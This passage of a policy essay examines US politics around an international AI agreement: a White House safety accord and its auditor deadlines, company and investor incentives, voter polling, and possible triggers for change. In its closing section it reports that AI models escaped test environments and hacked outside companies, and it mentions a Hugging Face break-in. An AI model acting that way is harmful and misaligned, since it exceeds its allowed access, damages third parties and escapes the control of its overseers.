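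Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Some companies were already doing part of what they promised.

In December the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, which it calls the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from a White House statement:

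| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

The auditors have no date by which they must finish their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who had not yet looked at any models. The commitments also do not slow anyone down.

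The accord could make an international agreement easier or harder to reach. It would help if the auditors developed methods that foreign inspectors could later use. China's state broadcaster argued in a September post that the United States should subject its own companies to outside audits before asking China to accept rules, and the accord's audits would address that complaint. But the accord also gives Trump a reason to say that he has dealt with the problem, and Beijing would hardly trust an auditor that OpenAI had chosen and paid.

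### What companies and their investors stand to lose

Companies that talk about slowing down want their rivals to slow down too. In 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, but neither adopted a formal pause of its own. Anthropic asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism". "Lawful" probably refers to competition law, because companies that agree with each other to delay products can be taken to court.

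A company's lobbying can reveal more than its statements. In October, a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers leaked to Politico. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. He attributes the draft's weakness to business interests. Anthropic could reply that a modest bill has a better chance of passing, but a company that expected disaster without tough rules would have reason to ask for more.

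AI companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres, which gives them a powerful reason to keep going. Spending the trillions that Ferguson thinks they may need would make them depend even more on growth. Suppose a company borrows $100 billion at 6% to build data centres. It owes $6 billion a year in interest whether or not it is allowed to train new models. It could still earn that money if an agreement let it keep selling access to existing models, but it might not if the agreement also restricted their use or if customers left for a rival outside the agreement. Lenders and shareholders would therefore fight a broad halt much harder than a limit on the largest training runs.

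The companies have different interests. Developers of frontier models could save money if none of them had to pay for the next, much larger training run. Nvidia would then sell fewer chips, though it would gain if a deal with Beijing loosened export controls. Smaller developers might welcome a limit on training runs that let them catch up.

Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. Once ordinary investors have paid for expected growth, a slowdown will cost more people money, which gives them a reason to oppose limits. But lawsuits may give AI companies more reason to want common limits if they have to pay for the damage their agents do. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in.

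The government could acquire a similar interest in growth. OpenAI reportedly suggested in July that it might give Washington a 5% stake and that other AI companies should do the same. A 5% stake in a company worth $1 trillion would be worth $50 billion, and a treaty that halved the company's value would cost the Treasury $25 billion. Even without a stake, any president has to worry about the stock market, which AI investment has helped to lift.

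### What voters say

Sixty-four percent of American adults think AI is developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only 8% think it is developing too slowly. The Associated Press-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

In the same poll, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. This is discouraging for politicians who justify racing by pointing to China, but people could call both aims important, so we can't tell from these answers which one they would give up.

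In an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, 76% chose safety and 12% chose innovation when asked "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" The margin of error was four points. Among Republicans, 73% chose safety and 18% chose innovation, according to *Trump and AI* (2026). However, the word "innovation" understates what a voter might lose, and mentioning a foreign rival could produce a different answer.

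Fear of falling behind China seems to weaken public support for slowing AI development. In a Politico poll, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that they were split on whether the country should slow down if that meant it might fall behind. Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead. An agreement that also bound China would remove part of that worry, but only for people who believed that China would comply.

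Other polls suggest broad support for oversight. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found 86% in favour of independent safety standards for AI companies. A Harvard CAPS/Harris poll found that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). Americans agree less about stopping AI development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that they want it slowed but not stopped. Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) describes a study in which just over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

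Public support for limits on AI can depend heavily on how a poll words the question. In polling by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop it until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues treat this as broad support for a moratorium. But many respondents may have thought companies could meet that condition in a year or two, and would not necessarily support a halt that might last decades.

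Popular support doesn't determine policy either. In 1982 most of the states that voted on a freeze of American and Soviet nuclear weapons approved it. President Reagan opposed the freeze and won 49 states two years later. He signed the INF Treaty in his second term, so public pressure may have helped bring him to negotiations, but he never accepted the freeze. On AI, 39% of adults trust neither party to do a good job. A politician could win their support by offering an international agreement, but might win it just as easily with new rules for data centres.

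### What could change their minds?

Another escape by an AI model could change minds, because incidents have already changed American policy. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked outside companies during tests. Both paused training and then largely resumed it with stronger safeguards. The incident channel, the accord and the SAFE AI Act followed within about four months. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complained in her office's announcement of the act, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

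However, the changes were mostly domestic, and a worse accident would not necessarily bring the two countries together. Congress would probably regulate American companies if an American model shut down American hospitals, but if a Chinese model did it, many members would call it an attack and demand tighter chip controls. Governments could reduce the danger of such a reaction by sharing evidence. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, thinks honestly showing what happened at Hugging Face would be a good way to influence China.

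**Warnings from laboratory staff.** Employees know more about unreleased models than senators do, and the New York Times reported that OpenAI had neglected staff warnings about security months before the Hugging Face attack. That history should make the next warning more persuasive to Congress. Trump is harder to persuade because he has already dismissed such warnings. The staff's letter could also encourage racing, since it warned that AI's capabilities may soon grow very fast, and an official who thinks the winner takes everything could read that as a reason to hurry. Engineers would have more influence if they refused to work on a dangerous system than if they signed a letter about it, provided their employer could not easily replace them.

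**A shrinking lead.** Even if Trump avoids cooperation because the United States is leading, the response to Kimi K3 in July suggests that losing the lead would not remove his objection. White House officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models and reportedly considered acting against Chinese open-weight models, and in November the Commerce Department tightened chip controls. The administration's first reaction was to try to rebuild the lead. If that failed, the United States might negotiate, as it did over multiple-warhead missiles once the Soviet Union's were nearly ready, but by then it would have less to offer.

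**Job losses.** About as many adults want the government to protect workers as want it to keep AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running on his interstate day and night. Mass unemployment could create a large coalition for slowing AI, but most of its members would want taxes, benefits or limits on automation, which Congress can provide without an agreement with China. A ceiling on frontier training would not protect jobs like Theusch's if existing models could already do them.

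Local opposition to data centres could have a stronger effect on diplomacy. If towns across the country refused to host them, American companies would slow down while Chinese companies did not, so the American companies would have a reason to ask for a limit that applied to both. But they could also build abroad, which Trump has said they would be forced to do.

An election could change the US position. Hashim and colleagues, who write for the newsletter Transformer, expect many more hearings once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Congress can demand the secret rules for vetting models and pay for research on inspections, but it can't negotiate with Xi. A new president could negotiate with him from January 2029. Transformer has published a poll in which voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown.

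Trump could probably get an AI treaty through the Senate more easily than a Democratic president could, though a Democrat might be more willing to sign one. Democratic senators would be likely to support a strict agreement from a president of either party, while many Republican senators would trust one only from a Republican. The INF Treaty got 93 votes under Ronald Reagan, a Republican. The New START treaty with Russia got 71 in 2010 under Barack Obama, a Democrat, including 13 from Republicans, after he promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex.
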